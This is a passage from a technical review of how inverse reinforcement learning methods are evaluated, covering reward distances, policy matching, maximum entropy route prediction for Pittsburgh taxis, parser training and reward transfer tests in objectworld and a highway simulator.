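The plain distance does poorly partly because Skalse and colleagues deliberately rescaled many of the rewards at random, shaped about half of them and shifted others. Ramachandran and Amir's rewards depended only on the state and came from a single Gaussian, which left less room for harmless differences, but their experiment had no step to remove those that remained.

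A learner may need more information than the expert's behaviour reveals to get a good STARC score. The two cats with different second choices behave identically in the open flat, but their rewards rank other policies differently, so the STARC distance between the rewards is positive. STARC can measure a learner's error here, but whichever distance is used, the learner still lacks the evidence to tell the two rewards apart.

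#### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) found that EPIC and DARD can fail to remove shaping when few of the possible transitions are sampled, and so report a large distance between equivalent rewards. For example, an agent in a 10 by 10 grid that can only move to adjacent squares makes fewer than 400 of at least 10,000 possible transitions. A new distance, SRRD, approached the correct value of zero with fewer samples in two simulated worlds. Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that STARC requires estimating value functions, which can take nearly as much computation as the policy training it was supposed to avoid.

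*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, treats a lower EPIC distance from the true reward as a sign of a better reward model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports less encouraging evidence from systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains a simulated robot on it and revises the reward after seeing the result. On ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards from four such systems had EPIC distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Among the four systems' rewards, distance had almost no relation to the robots' scores, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on four others.

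The result is consistent with Gleave and colleagues' guarantee, which is too loose to help at these distances. If all the rewards are of similar size, at a distance of 0.2 it allows a loss larger than any two policies could produce. The scores also depend on how easily a robot can learn from a reward within a fixed amount of training. Policy loss leaves this out when a planner finds the optimal policy exactly. And *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured distance only on transitions from a competent policy, the kind of coverage that made Mirage look almost perfect.

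## Neu and Szepesvári, 2007: counting disagreements with the expert's policy

Reward loss and policy loss both require a true reward, which nobody has for a real expert. In 2007, Neu and Szepesvári instead measured how far a learned policy's choices differ from the expert's, which researchers can estimate from recordings alone. They trained their method to reduce this disagreement and then judged it by the same measure.

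Neu and Szepesvári proposed combining two ways of learning from demonstrations. Direct methods fit a policy to the recorded actions, but have little data for states that the expert avoids. Indirect methods infer a reward and plan with it, which gives a reasoned choice of action even in those states. Neu and Szepesvári planned with a reward, as an indirect method would, then judged the reward by how well the resulting actions matched the expert's, as a direct method would.

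### Tuning a reward until the actions match

The reward is again a weighted sum of features. For any set of weights, the algorithm solves the MDP and turns the resulting values into action probabilities, using the same exponential formula as Ramachandran and Amir's model of an expert who makes mistakes. A parameter β plays the part of their α. The algorithm then computes the disagreement with the expert's policy, π_E:

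J(π) = Σ μ_E(s) (π(a|s) − π_E(a|s))².

The sum runs over all states s and actions a, and μ_E(s) is the share of time the expert spends in state s. During training, the algorithm estimates μ_E and π_E by counting visits and actions in the recordings. It changes the weights in the direction that reduces J, solves the MDP again and repeats.

The optimal policy can switch abruptly as the weights change, so the values have kinks. Neu and Szepesvári proved that the values still have a well-defined slope for almost every set of weights. The slope with respect to one weight is the value the current optimal policy would have if that weight's feature alone were the reward.

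Reward ambiguity also makes it hard to choose the size of each step. Many sets of weights produce the same policy, so a large step in the weights may barely change the behaviour while a small one changes it a lot. Neu and Szepesvári tested three versions of their method. One used the natural gradient, which measures each step by how much it changes the policy. The other two used plain gradients, either alone or with RPROP, which adapts the step sizes.

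J is easiest to interpret when both policies are deterministic. Each state where they differ then adds twice the fraction of time the expert spends there, because the probabilities of two actions each differ by 1. A J of 0.02 therefore means the policies differ in states where the expert spends 1 per cent of its time.

### The feature-scaling counterexample

Neu and Szepesvári preferred counting disagreements to measuring value under the true reward because they wanted to recover the expert's policy and because they distrusted Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about value. Under that guarantee, a policy's value is within ε of the expert's if their feature expectations are within ε of each other, but Neu and Szepesvári objected that this helps only if the features are scaled correctly.

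Their counterexample has two features with equal true weights of √2/2, or about 0.71. The expert's total for the first feature is 0 and its total for the second is positive. The learner matches the second total exactly but falls short by ε on the first. (The paper prints the learner's second total as 0, but the calculation works only if it equals the expert's.)

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the expert's second total is 1. The learner has measured the first feature in kilometres, but the expert's reward uses metres, so the feature's true contribution is 1,000 times as large. The table shows the effect of increasing this factor.

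| True scale of the first feature | Expert's value | Learner's value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | −6.36 | −9 |

The learner's policy and the distance it measured are the same in every row. If the true scales of the two features are λ₁ and λ₂, the ratio is 1 − (λ₁/λ₂)ε/μ₂, where μ₂ is the expert's second total. This ratio falls without limit as λ₁/λ₂ grows.

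This doesn't refute the bound, because Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't cover this reward. They assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Multiplying a feature by 1,000 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 1,000, which makes the first weight 707. Dividing the whole reward by 708 brings the weights back within the limit without changing any preferences. The expert's value is then 0.001 and the learner's is −0.009, so the difference is just under 0.01, which is within the bound.

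The example also breaks two assumptions before any rescaling, but it doesn't depend on either violation. The original weights add up to 1.41, but the proof only requires the weight vector to have a length of at most 1, which it does. The learner's first total is negative, which is impossible if features lie between 0 and 1, but reversing the signs of that feature and its weight gives the same values.

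The bound therefore still holds, because it limits the difference between two values, while Neu and Szepesvári wanted a limit on their ratio. Their complaint still matters in practice, because a margin of 0.01 in the rescaled problem is ten times the expert's entire value, and nobody can tell how small the margin needs to be without knowing the true weights. Matching actions avoids this difficulty, since rescaling a feature doesn't change which rewards the features can express or which policies those rewards produce.

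### Random features on a 10 by 10 grid

The first experiment used a 10 by 10 grid with four moves that each succeeded 70 per cent of the time. Neu and Szepesvári built the true reward from five essentially random features, with weights drawn between −1 and 1. They gave the learners 10 trajectories of 100 steps from an optimal policy, and compared three versions of their method with Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method under three conditions.

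In the original condition, the learners had the features that made up the true reward. In the transformed condition, a random invertible matrix mixed the five features, but some weighted sum of the mixtures still gave the true reward exactly. In the perturbed condition, each feature had random noise of up to half its maximum, so the learners could generally only approximate the true reward.

The table gives the average J of the optimal policy for each recovered reward, with the deviation in brackets. For the max-margin method, the table uses the best policy from 100 rounds.

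| Method | Original features | Transformed features | Perturbed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0 (0) | 0.0163 (0.0165) |
| RPROP | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0110 (0.0076) | 0.0197 (0.0179) |
| Plain gradient | 0.0011 (0.0068) | 0.0256 (0.0237) | 0.1377 (0.3428) |
| Max-margin | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0702 (0.0228) | 0.2473 (0.3007) |

With the original features, every method's policy stayed close to the expert's. Even the max-margin policy differed only in states that took up about 2.4 per cent of the expert's time. With perturbed features, the max-margin figure rose to about 12 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for the natural gradient.

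The transformed condition bears most directly on the counterexample, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The max-margin error rose only from 0.0473 to 0.0702, while its standard deviation with the original features was 0.1476. That deviation is three times the mean, which suggests that a few bad runs caused most of the original error. The plain gradient's first entry may be a misprint. Its standard deviation is six times its mean, which requires at least 35 runs because errors can't be negative, but the paper's gridworld plots average 10 and 25 runs.

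A larger problem is that the gradient methods trained on an estimate of J, the same measure used to compare the methods. The max-margin method aims only to match feature totals, and with five features and 100 squares, many policies can have nearly the same totals while choosing different actions. J doesn't show whether the max-margin method's extra disagreements with the expert lost much value. Neu and Szepesvári had written the true reward themselves, so they could have reported the value lost, but they reported only J. In Choi and Kim's later gridworlds, policy matching lost very little value, which suggests that its success wasn't due only to the choice of measure.

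### Sailing on a 4 by 4 lake

The second experiment used a sailing problem devised by Robert Vanderbei, whose rules appear in a Princeton University course handout, *Dynamic Programming* (2000). A skipper crosses a lake marked with a grid of points, choosing one of eight headings at each point to reach the destination as quickly as possible. The wind can shift whenever the boat reaches a new point. A leg takes longer the closer the boat points to the wind, and sailing straight into the wind takes infinite time. The boat is also delayed when the wind changes from one side of it to the other.

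Neu and Szepesvári replaced the infinite time with a reward weight of −100,000. The weights for the other wind angles and the delay ranged from −1 to −4. On a 4 by 4 lake, they counted the share of states in which the learned policy's action differed from the optimal one, which they considered a more tangible measure than J. On average over five runs, the policy learned with the natural gradient differed from the expert's in clearly fewer states than the policy learned with the max-margin method.

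This count weights every state equally, whether or not the expert ever reaches it. It also weights all mistakes equally, although the penalty for sailing into the wind is 25,000 times the penalty for the next worst heading.

### High agreement and a terrible score

Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much that can matter. They ran policy matching on the sailing problem with 5,120 expert trajectories and reported the share of states where the learner's action matched the expert's, along with the value of the learner's policy under the true reward. They also tested Syed and Schapire's game method and a maximum likelihood method, which searches for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable.

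Each method depends on how a change in the weights affects the values. Ratia and colleagues calculated this effect in three ways: in full, by assuming that the policy stays fixed when the reward changes slightly, and by looking only one step ahead. The expert's value was −11.76.

| Method | Full calculation | Fixed policy | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 93.87% match, value −11.76 | 93.91%, −11.76 | 94.53%, −11.76 |
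| Policy matching | 90.90%, −1,630 | 91.05%, −2,035 | 93.91%, −416 |
| Game method | 83.87%, −15,440 | 85.43%, −395 | 86.29%, −16,814 |

The maximum likelihood learner and policy matching each have an entry with 93.91 per cent agreement, but the first has the expert's value and the second has a loss of about 400. The maximum likelihood learner differed from the expert in 6 per cent of states with no visible loss of value, so a count of disagreements overstates its errors. For policy matching, Ratia and colleagues traced most of the loss to a few moves against the wind. Ignoring discounting, one such move in every 250 voyages would account for the entire loss of 400. The best version of the game method agreed with the expert in far fewer states than policy matching did, but it had a slightly higher value than any version of policy matching.

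Arora and Doshi likewise warn in their survey that a difference in a single state can have a significant effect. The form of the training measure may also have contributed to the policy-matching result. A squared difference can add at most 2 for each visit, however low the probability the learner assigns to the expert's action. The maximum likelihood method uses the logarithm of that probability, so its penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

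Ratia and colleagues also criticised gridworlds with random rewards, because a learner can do well just by finding the goal. They built a grid where the agent must follow a narrow passage past a pit to reach a slightly better corner. With the full calculation, all three methods scored above 0.95 there, compared with the expert's 0.996, so the large differences on the lake depended on the severe penalty for one kind of mistake. Neither of their measures compares the recovered reward with the true one.

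### Matching actions with the wrong reward

In the cat's flat, a reward can match the expert's actions perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose an observer records 100 steps from a cat that starts in the hall, spends one step there and 99 in the kitchen, and never enters the bedroom. The bedroom then has no weight in J, so a learner that would stay in the bedroom forever if placed there still has a J of 0.

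The training measure can give a false reward a better score than the true one. With β at 1, the true reward of 0, 0, 1 for the bedroom, hall and kitchen gives a J of 0.17, because the exponential formula makes the modelled cat leave the kitchen 29 per cent of the time. A reward of 0, −1, 1 gives a lower J of 0.04, because disliking the hall makes the modelled cat more likely to stay in the kitchen. But if somebody shuts the kitchen door, a cat in the hall with this false reward would go to the bedroom, though the real cat has no preference between the two rooms. Doubling the true reward also lowers J to 0.04, and larger multiples lower it further. All these rewards get a perfect 0 in Neu and Szepesvári's final scoring, which uses the optimal policy for each reward.

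This is consistent with their aim of recovering a policy. In *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Neu and Szepesvári wrote that the rewards in this method serve "only for parameterizing the class of policies available".

Recent work tends to score behaviour and rewards separately. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses one measure for the difference between the expert's and the learner's trajectories and another for the error in the reward's parameters. *DIML* (2026), which infers several learning agents' payoffs from their behaviour, warns that a method can fit the agents' actions well and still recover the wrong incentives. The paper therefore measures errors in the differences between payoffs and tests predictions after changing how the agents learn.

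*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) calls action matching the standard measure when imitation is the only goal, but adds that it requires data held back from training. Neu and Szepesvári didn't need held-out data in their simulations because they had programmed the expert and could compare the learner with the expert's complete policy. With a human expert, researchers have only the recorded choices.

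## Taxi routes and parse trees, 2008 and 2009: predicting unseen human choices

Researchers who study people instead of simulated experts can use held-out prediction, which tests a model on recorded choices left out of its training. Two studies, in 2008 and 2009, used it on a large scale, one to predict taxi drivers' routes and the other to predict how human annotators had diagrammed newspaper sentences.

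### The least committed distribution over routes

The taxi study introduced maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Abbeel and Ng had required the learner to match the expert's feature expectations, but many mixtures of behaviour can match them. Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy to choose among these mixtures. They took the distribution over paths that matches the observed features and otherwise spreads its probability as evenly as possible, because any other would imply preferences that the features don't require.

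Suppose three routes join two places, with 0, 1 and 2 miles of interstate, and a driver averages 1.5 miles of interstate per trip. The driver could reach that average by splitting the trips evenly between the second and third routes, or by taking the first a quarter of the time and the third the rest. The maximum entropy distribution has the same average and gives the three routes probabilities of 11.6, 26.8 and 61.6 per cent.

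When every action has a certain outcome, the distribution always has the form

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ).

Here ζ is a path, f_ζ lists its feature totals, and θ lists the reward weights, so θ·f_ζ is the path's total reward. Dividing by Z(θ), the sum of exp(θ·f_ζ) over all paths, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. In the example, the weight on interstate driving is 0.83 per mile, so each extra interstate mile makes a route 2.3 times as likely.

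The algorithm finds the weights by comparing the drivers' average feature totals with the model's. If the model uses too much interstate, the algorithm lowers the weight on interstate driving, and it keeps adjusting the weights until the totals match. These weights also maximise the probability of the recorded paths. On a road network, the search can't get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best solution, and the algorithm adds up the exponentials one road at a time instead of listing every path.

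The method therefore selects one distribution over behaviour. It also rules out a reward of zero everywhere for any driver who favours some routes, since zero weights would make all routes equally likely. But it doesn't establish whether the weights are the driver's own. The driver in the example might take the second route on weekdays and the third equally often at other times, and never take the first. The average would still be 1.5 miles, so the method would return the same weight and give the first route an 11.6 per cent chance.

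*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes maximum entropy as a way to break ties between rewards. A tie-breaking rule gives a definite answer but adds no information about the driver.

### The Pittsburgh taxi study

#### Data and models

Ziebart and colleagues collected 12 weeks of GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They treated the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each possible move between segments. Each trip's destination is its end state, and all trips share one set of reward weights. The 22 features measure the miles driven by road type, speed category and number of lanes, and count the times the driver goes straight or makes each kind of turn.

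They split the records wherever a taxi had stopped for long enough, which gave about 13,000 trips, and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too noisy or too cyclic. The filter is reasonable, since a taxi driving in circles may have no destination, but it means the scores cover only journeys that appeared to have one. They trained the models on 20 per cent of the remaining trips, or about 1,850, and tested them on the other 7,403. Every model received the origin and destination of each test trip and had to predict the route between them.

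One competing method was maximum margin planning, which looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated routes clearly better than the alternatives. Another was the action-based likelihood that Ramachandran and Amir had used, in which the driver chooses separately at each junction. When three equally good routes lead to the same place but two share their first road, the action-based model splits the probability equally at the first junction. It therefore gives the separate route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, whereas the maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

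The better split depends on how drivers choose between routes, and testing the models' predictions can help to show which one that is. If the two overlapping routes differ by only one block, a driver may think of them as a single route, and 50, 25 and 25 would be a better description.

#### Results

Ziebart and colleagues used three measures. The first is the average percentage of route distance that the predicted path shares with the real one. The second is the percentage of trips on which at least 90 per cent of the distance matches. The third is the average log probability the model assigns to the path the driver took, where values closer to zero are better.

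| Model | Distance matched | Trips with a 90% match | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by estimated travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model came first on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that its lead was statistically significant. The action-based model has two rows because its most likely path can differ from the lowest-cost path under its own weights, whereas the two are always the same in the maximum entropy model.

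The method in the first row learns no preferences. It uses road speeds to pick the quickest route, yet it already matches 72.38 per cent of the distance. The best model matches 78.79 per cent, a gain of 6.41 percentage points. Most trips probably have only a few sensible routes, so very different rewards will lead to routes that overlap for much of the journey. The best model's score is therefore much weaker evidence about the reward than it sounds.

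The improvement doesn't show that the drivers cared about anything besides time, either, because some of it may come from better estimates of travel time. The baseline estimated speed from road category and ignored delays at junctions. The maximum entropy model learned costs for turns, plus a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds for each road segment. Turns and junctions take time, so a driver who wanted only to arrive quickly would also tend to avoid them.

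Nobody knows the highest score a model could have reached. In the follow-up paper *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) asked 21 students who drove regularly to choose between routes they knew. For one pair of places, no route won more than 8 of the 21 votes under any conditions. A model given the exact popularity of each route, but not the driver's identity, would be right at most 38 per cent of the time there if it had to name one route.

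Log probability handles this kind of disagreement better because it scores the whole distribution. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum entropy model gave the real path a typical probability of about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 2,700 for the action-based model. Ziebart and colleagues describe the scored paths as part of the training set in their text but as withheld in the caption to their results, and only withheld paths would test held-out prediction. The training and held-out scores would probably be close, since a model with 22 features and some 1,850 training trips is unlikely to overfit much.

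A second uncertainty, which could matter more, is which paths were used to compute the log probability. To save time, Ziebart and colleagues trained their model on a limited class of reasonably good paths, not all possible ones. If they also used that class to compute the log probability, the model divided its probability among fewer paths, which raises the score of each. They don't say whether the action-based model had the same advantage. The two matching measures avoid this problem because they compare only the predicted path with the real one.

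#### Adding context and individual roads

In the follow-up, Ziebart and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of the trips and tested on the rest. They added information about the time of day, accidents, congestion and closures, and gave each road segment its own weight to represent qualities missing from their data. The model now matched 82.6 per cent of the distance, compared with 72.5 per cent for the fastest route. The baseline score had barely changed, so the test trips were probably no easier than before. Because several things changed at once, the result doesn't show which of them helped.

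The weights for individual roads make the reward harder to interpret. A low penalty for one street may mean only that taxis often use it, and it is no help in another city. These weights may well have improved the predictions, but they reveal less about what drivers want than a general penalty for left turns does.

The same paper also gives good evidence for predicting routes by planning with a reward. Its other baseline was a Markov model, which predicts each move from what drivers did at the same junction on earlier trips to the same area. This model matched only about 62 per cent of the distance, less than predicting the fastest route did. It has too few examples for most combinations of junction and destination, whereas a reward can be used to predict routes even between places that no driver in the training data had connected.

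The advantage is smaller where counting works well. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009) modelled how 12,248 Americans had spent a day, using 80 per cent of the data for training. It measured how many bits each model needed to record a withheld day's activities, with fewer bits indicating better prediction. The paper's model needed 118.3 bits and a Markov model with no reward needed 122.6. The results were preliminary, but a difference of under 4 per cent is weak evidence that a reward explains how people spend their day.

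### Parsing sentences as a decision problem

In *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Neu and Szepesvári applied inverse reinforcement learning to parsing. A parser is a program that works out a sentence's structure and represents it as a tree. In their version, each state is a partly built tree, and each action uses a grammar rule to split a phrase into smaller parts. For example, in "It was love at first sight", the parser can divide the last five words into "was" and "love at first sight", or into "was love" and "at first sight". Each rule's score serves as the reward, and the best tree has the highest total score.

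The experts were the human annotators of the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with hand-drawn parse trees. Neu and Szepesvári used sentences of up to 15 words from its *Wall Street Journal* section and had 3,392 rule scores to learn. Held-out prediction suits this task very well because a parser's purpose is to produce correct trees for new sentences. It doesn't matter whether any annotator preferred particular rules.

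They adapted five methods: Abbeel and Ng's projection method, Syed and Schapire's game method, maximum margin planning, their own policy matching, and maximum entropy. They also tested the perceptron, a simplified form of maximum margin planning. As a baseline, they scored each rule based on how often the annotators had used it. Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of the parser's phrases that are correct with the share of the correct phrases it finds.

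The experiments show why the test sentences must be new. When trained on a single section of the corpus, the game method had the highest F1 on its training sentences, 96.66, but came fourth on unseen sentences, with 69.80. Maximum margin planning fitted the training sentences slightly less well but had the highest F1 on the unseen ones, 70.94.

#### One test set or ten

Parsing researchers normally trained on sections 2 to 21 of the corpus, used section 22 to choose settings, and reported the score on section 23. Neu and Szepesvári started with this split, then also ran cross-validation. They divided sections 2 to 22 into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, repeated this until each part had been tested, and averaged the scores. The table gives the results with a penalty on large weights. "Errors removed" is the share of the baseline's shortfall from a perfect F1 that the method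 removed. The cross-validation figures apply the same formula to the average scores.

| Method | F1, single test set | Errors removed | Average F1, cross-validation | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.47 | – | 86.12 | – |
| Perceptron | 86.73 | 14.6% | 87.25 | 8.1% |
| Game method | 87.02 | 16.4% | 86.09 | −0.2% |
| Maximum entropy | 87.69 | 20.7% | 88.16 | 14.7% |
| Maximum margin planning | 88.11 | 23.4% | 87.91 | 12.9% |
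| Policy matching | 88.58 | 26.5% | 88.46 | 16.9% |

(The projection method did worse than the baseline with every size of training set, and the cross-validation results leave it out.)

On the single test set, Neu and Szepesvári's own method, policy matching, removed 26.46 per cent of the errors, and maximum entropy removed 20.73 per cent. Under cross-validation, the difference in F1 shrank from 0.89 to 0.30, while each method's score typically varied by about 0.65 from one part of the data to another. They found no significant difference between policy matching, maximum entropy and maximum margin planning, but ten scores per method are too few to reveal a small difference.

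The game method's result changed most between section 23 and cross-validation. It removed a sixth of the baseline's errors on section 23 but none on average under cross-validation. Section 23 was also 1.65 points harder for the baseline than the rest of the corpus. This difference distorts comparisons because it did not affect every method equally, and policy matching even scored slightly higher on section 23 than under cross-validation. Neu and Szepesvári warned that the usual practice of reporting results on one test section may lead to false conclusions.

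The taxi study, too, split its trips into training and test sets only once. The test set was large, so a few unusual trips are unlikely to explain the maximum entropy model's lead of 1.05 points over the best rival. But a single split can't show how much the ranking depends on which 1,850 trips were used for training. The trips came from only 25 people, and the same driver could have trips in both sets. Holding back all the trips of a few drivers would have shown whether the weights also predict the routes of new drivers.

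### Different rewards with the same predictions

Researchers can test a proposed reward on held-out choices without knowing the true one, and poor predictions can count against it. In the taxi data, estimated travel time alone predicted routes less well than a reward function with learned weights for turns and types of road. Ziebart and colleagues went further and wrote that they learn "the metric that the driver is actually trying to optimize". Prediction scores can't establish this, because two rewards that give every route the same probability will get the same score, however many trips the researchers hold back.

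For example, in one set of feature totals that they print, the miles by road type add up to 5.6, as do the miles by speed and the miles by number of lanes, because each group divides up the same journey. If the weight on every road type rose by 20 seconds per mile and the weight on every speed category fell by 20, the journey's total would stay the same, because the 112 seconds added would cancel the 112 subtracted. The changes would also cancel on any other route, so no prediction would change.

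Ziebart and colleagues plot the costs of road type and road speed separately. Raising every cost in one group and lowering every cost in the other by the same amount would fit the data equally well. This shift preserves differences within a group, such as the extra cost of a local road over a highway. But the weights on individual roads can fully offset changes in those differences too. The penalty on large weights then selects among these equivalent rewards, as it did in Ng and Russell's grids.

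Potential-based shaping has the same effect. Suppose one driver doesn't care about hills, while another feels that each metre of climbing adds a second to the trip and each metre of descent saves one. Every route between two addresses has the same net change in height, so the second driver adjusts all of their times by the same amount, and the two drivers have identical route probabilities. Recording trips to more destinations doesn't distinguish the drivers, because the adjustment is still the same for every route to a given destination.

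Even when an expert's choices are partly random, observing them in a single environment cannot reveal whether the reward has been shaped. Cao and colleagues show that observing an expert act on the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine that reward up to a constant.

This result depends on the model of choice being right, and predictions can't fully check that either. Economists have long used a similar model, dynamic discrete choice, in which a person always takes the best option, but partly for reasons the researcher can't see. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* proves that, under a standard assumption about how those reasons vary, this model gives exactly the same choice probabilities as one in which the person values randomness for its own sake. The difference matters to a navigation system's designer. If a taxi driver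 leaves the usual route for a hidden reason, such as a street party, the detour is worth copying, but a random detour isn't.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still consider it one of the basic problems of both fields that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Prediction and route planning have meanwhile improved greatly. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality worldwide. According to Rawat and Rust, its model has 360 million parameters and learned from 110 million trips.

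The remaining ambiguity can matter when road conditions change. Suppose that every interstate in a city is fast. One driver uses the interstates because they are fast, and another because they have no traffic lights. A model that assigns reward to speed and one that assigns it to road type could predict both drivers' withheld trips equally well. If the city lowered the speed limit on its interstates to 35 miles per hour, the first driver would look for another route, but the second might stay on the interstates.

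## Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010 and 2011: trying the learned reward in new environments

Ng and Russell claimed that a reward is the most transferable description of a task, and Abbeel and Ng repeated the claim in 2004. The claim is plausible for the true reward. A recovered reward is less certain to transfer, since it may fit the expert's behaviour only because of some peculiarity of the environment where the expert acted. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) put the claim more carefully in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, writing that each task is consistent with many rewards, but not all of those rewards are portable.

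A transfer test directly checks whether a recovered reward works in a new environment, by planning with it there. The driving simulator experiments had varied the traffic and the taxi study had tested new journeys, but the gridworld experiments of 2000 and 2004 scored each learner in the same environment where the expert had acted. Ramachandran and Amir did the same in 2007 and left changed transition probabilities as an open question. Levine and colleagues made transfer central to their two papers of 2010 and 2011.

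### Building features for a new environment

A reward that lists a number for every state cannot be used in an environment with different states. A reward based on features still works there, because it gives the same reward to any state with the same features. The difficulty is choosing the features, which Abbeel and Ng had done themselves for their gridworld learner.

Levine, Popović and Koltun's (2010) algorithm, FIRL, starts with a large collection of simple features and builds useful ones by joining them with "and". For instance, it can combine "driving fast" and "close to a police car" into "driving fast close to a police car". FIRL alternates between finding a reward that fits the demonstrations and rebuilding the features to describe that reward better. Levine and colleagues wrote that these features could be used to transfer the reward to "any novel environment on which the component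 features are well defined".

One of their tests used a simulated highway and two driving styles. The "lawful" driver was supposed to avoid speeding in the right lane, and the "outlaw" driver to avoid speeding near police cars. The table gives Levine and colleagues' results for the lawful style. MMPBoost is a version of maximum margin planning that also constructs features. In this test, it started with a single feature for driving at speed 1.

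| Driver | Actions mispredicted | Distance between feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, started with the speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

FIRL and maximum margin planning disagreed with the expert's actions at similar rates, although FIRL drove at about the expert's speed and maximum margin planning at less than half of it. Average speed can also mislead. The MMPBoost driver matched the expert's average to three decimal places, but Levine and colleagues saw when they watched the car that it sometimes sped in the right lane, the one thing a lawful driver was supposed to avoid. None of the three measures gives the value lost under the true reward, which Levine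 and colleagues made their main score the following year.

### A reward that can ignore irrelevant features

The 2011 method, GPIRL, models the reward as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. It expects two states to have similar rewards if their features are similar, and it measures similarity by

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σᵢ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

Here x and x′ list the features of two states, β sets how much rewards vary overall, and λᵢ is the relevance of feature i. If λᵢ is zero, feature i has no effect on the reward. The algorithm looks for rewards and relevance weights that together make the demonstrations probable under the taxi study's maximum entropy model, which treats the expert as partly random. A penalty pushes the relevance of unhelpful features towards zero. In a new environment, GPIRL computes each state's features and predicts the state's reward from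 the rewards learned for similar states.

The Gaussian process also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which is greatest for states unlike any in training. In their experiments, Levine and colleagues ignored this uncertainty and planned with the average prediction. They suggested that a later version could avoid states with very uncertain rewards, or show the expert where another demonstration would help.

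### The two test environments

#### Objectworld

Objectworld is a square grid with coloured objects scattered at random. The agent can step in four directions or stay still, and 30 per cent of the time it moves in a different, random direction. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. The true reward is positive in squares both within 3 squares of an object with outer colour 1 and within 2 squares of one with outer colour 2. It is negative in other squares within 3 squares of an object with outer colour 1, and zero everywhere else. Inner colours and any other outer colours are distractions that do not affect the reward.

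A weighted sum of separate distance features cannot express this rule in general, because being close to outer colour 2 would add the same amount everywhere. Under the true reward, that closeness turns a penalty into a bonus near outer colour 1 and makes no difference elsewhere.

The learners received the distance to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour, either as a number or as yes-or-no features such as "within 5 squares". On a 32 by 32 grid with two colours, this gives 4 numerical features or 128 yes-or-no features. Each demonstration lasted 8 steps, so 16 of them could cover at most an eighth of the 1,024 squares.

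#### The highway

The second environment was a three-lane highway on which the other vehicles travelled at a constant speed and the learner could drive up to four times as fast. Every other vehicle was either a car or a motorcycle, and either civilian or police. The true reward favoured driving as fast as possible but penalised exceeding double the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. The features included the learner's current speed and lane, and its distances to the nearest vehicle of each kind. As in objectworld, the effect of one feature depended on another, because high speed was penalised only near the police.

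Levine and colleagues used simulated demonstrations of this style and also had a person drive in it. The 2004 driving experiment had no true reward for its human driver, but here the researchers wrote a reward describing the assigned style, which let them score learners numerically even when the demonstrations came from a person. This assumes that the person was pursuing the assigned reward, so a learner could still score poorly because of how the person drove.

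### Scores at home and away

The main comparison was between GPIRL, FIRL and maximum entropy, with and without a prior that favours sparse weights. Levine and colleagues also ran Abbeel and Ng's projection method, maximum margin planning, MMPBoost, Syed and Schapire's game method and another margin-based method, all of which did worse. They measured policy loss, which they called expected value difference, first in the environment where each method had learned and then in four new random ones. They repeated every test eight times. (Levine and colleagues' poster gives ten new object layouts instead of four.)

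In objectworld, GPIRL consistently performed as well as the true reward once it had at least 16 demonstrations, even as the number of distracting colours grew. Its rewards also worked well in new layouts. The other methods improved with more data but never matched it. Maximum entropy could not represent the rule. FIRL assumes an optimal expert, and Levine and colleagues thought the imperfect demonstrations probably explained its poorer results. FIRL learned an overly complicated reward that made the expert's mistakes look deliberate.

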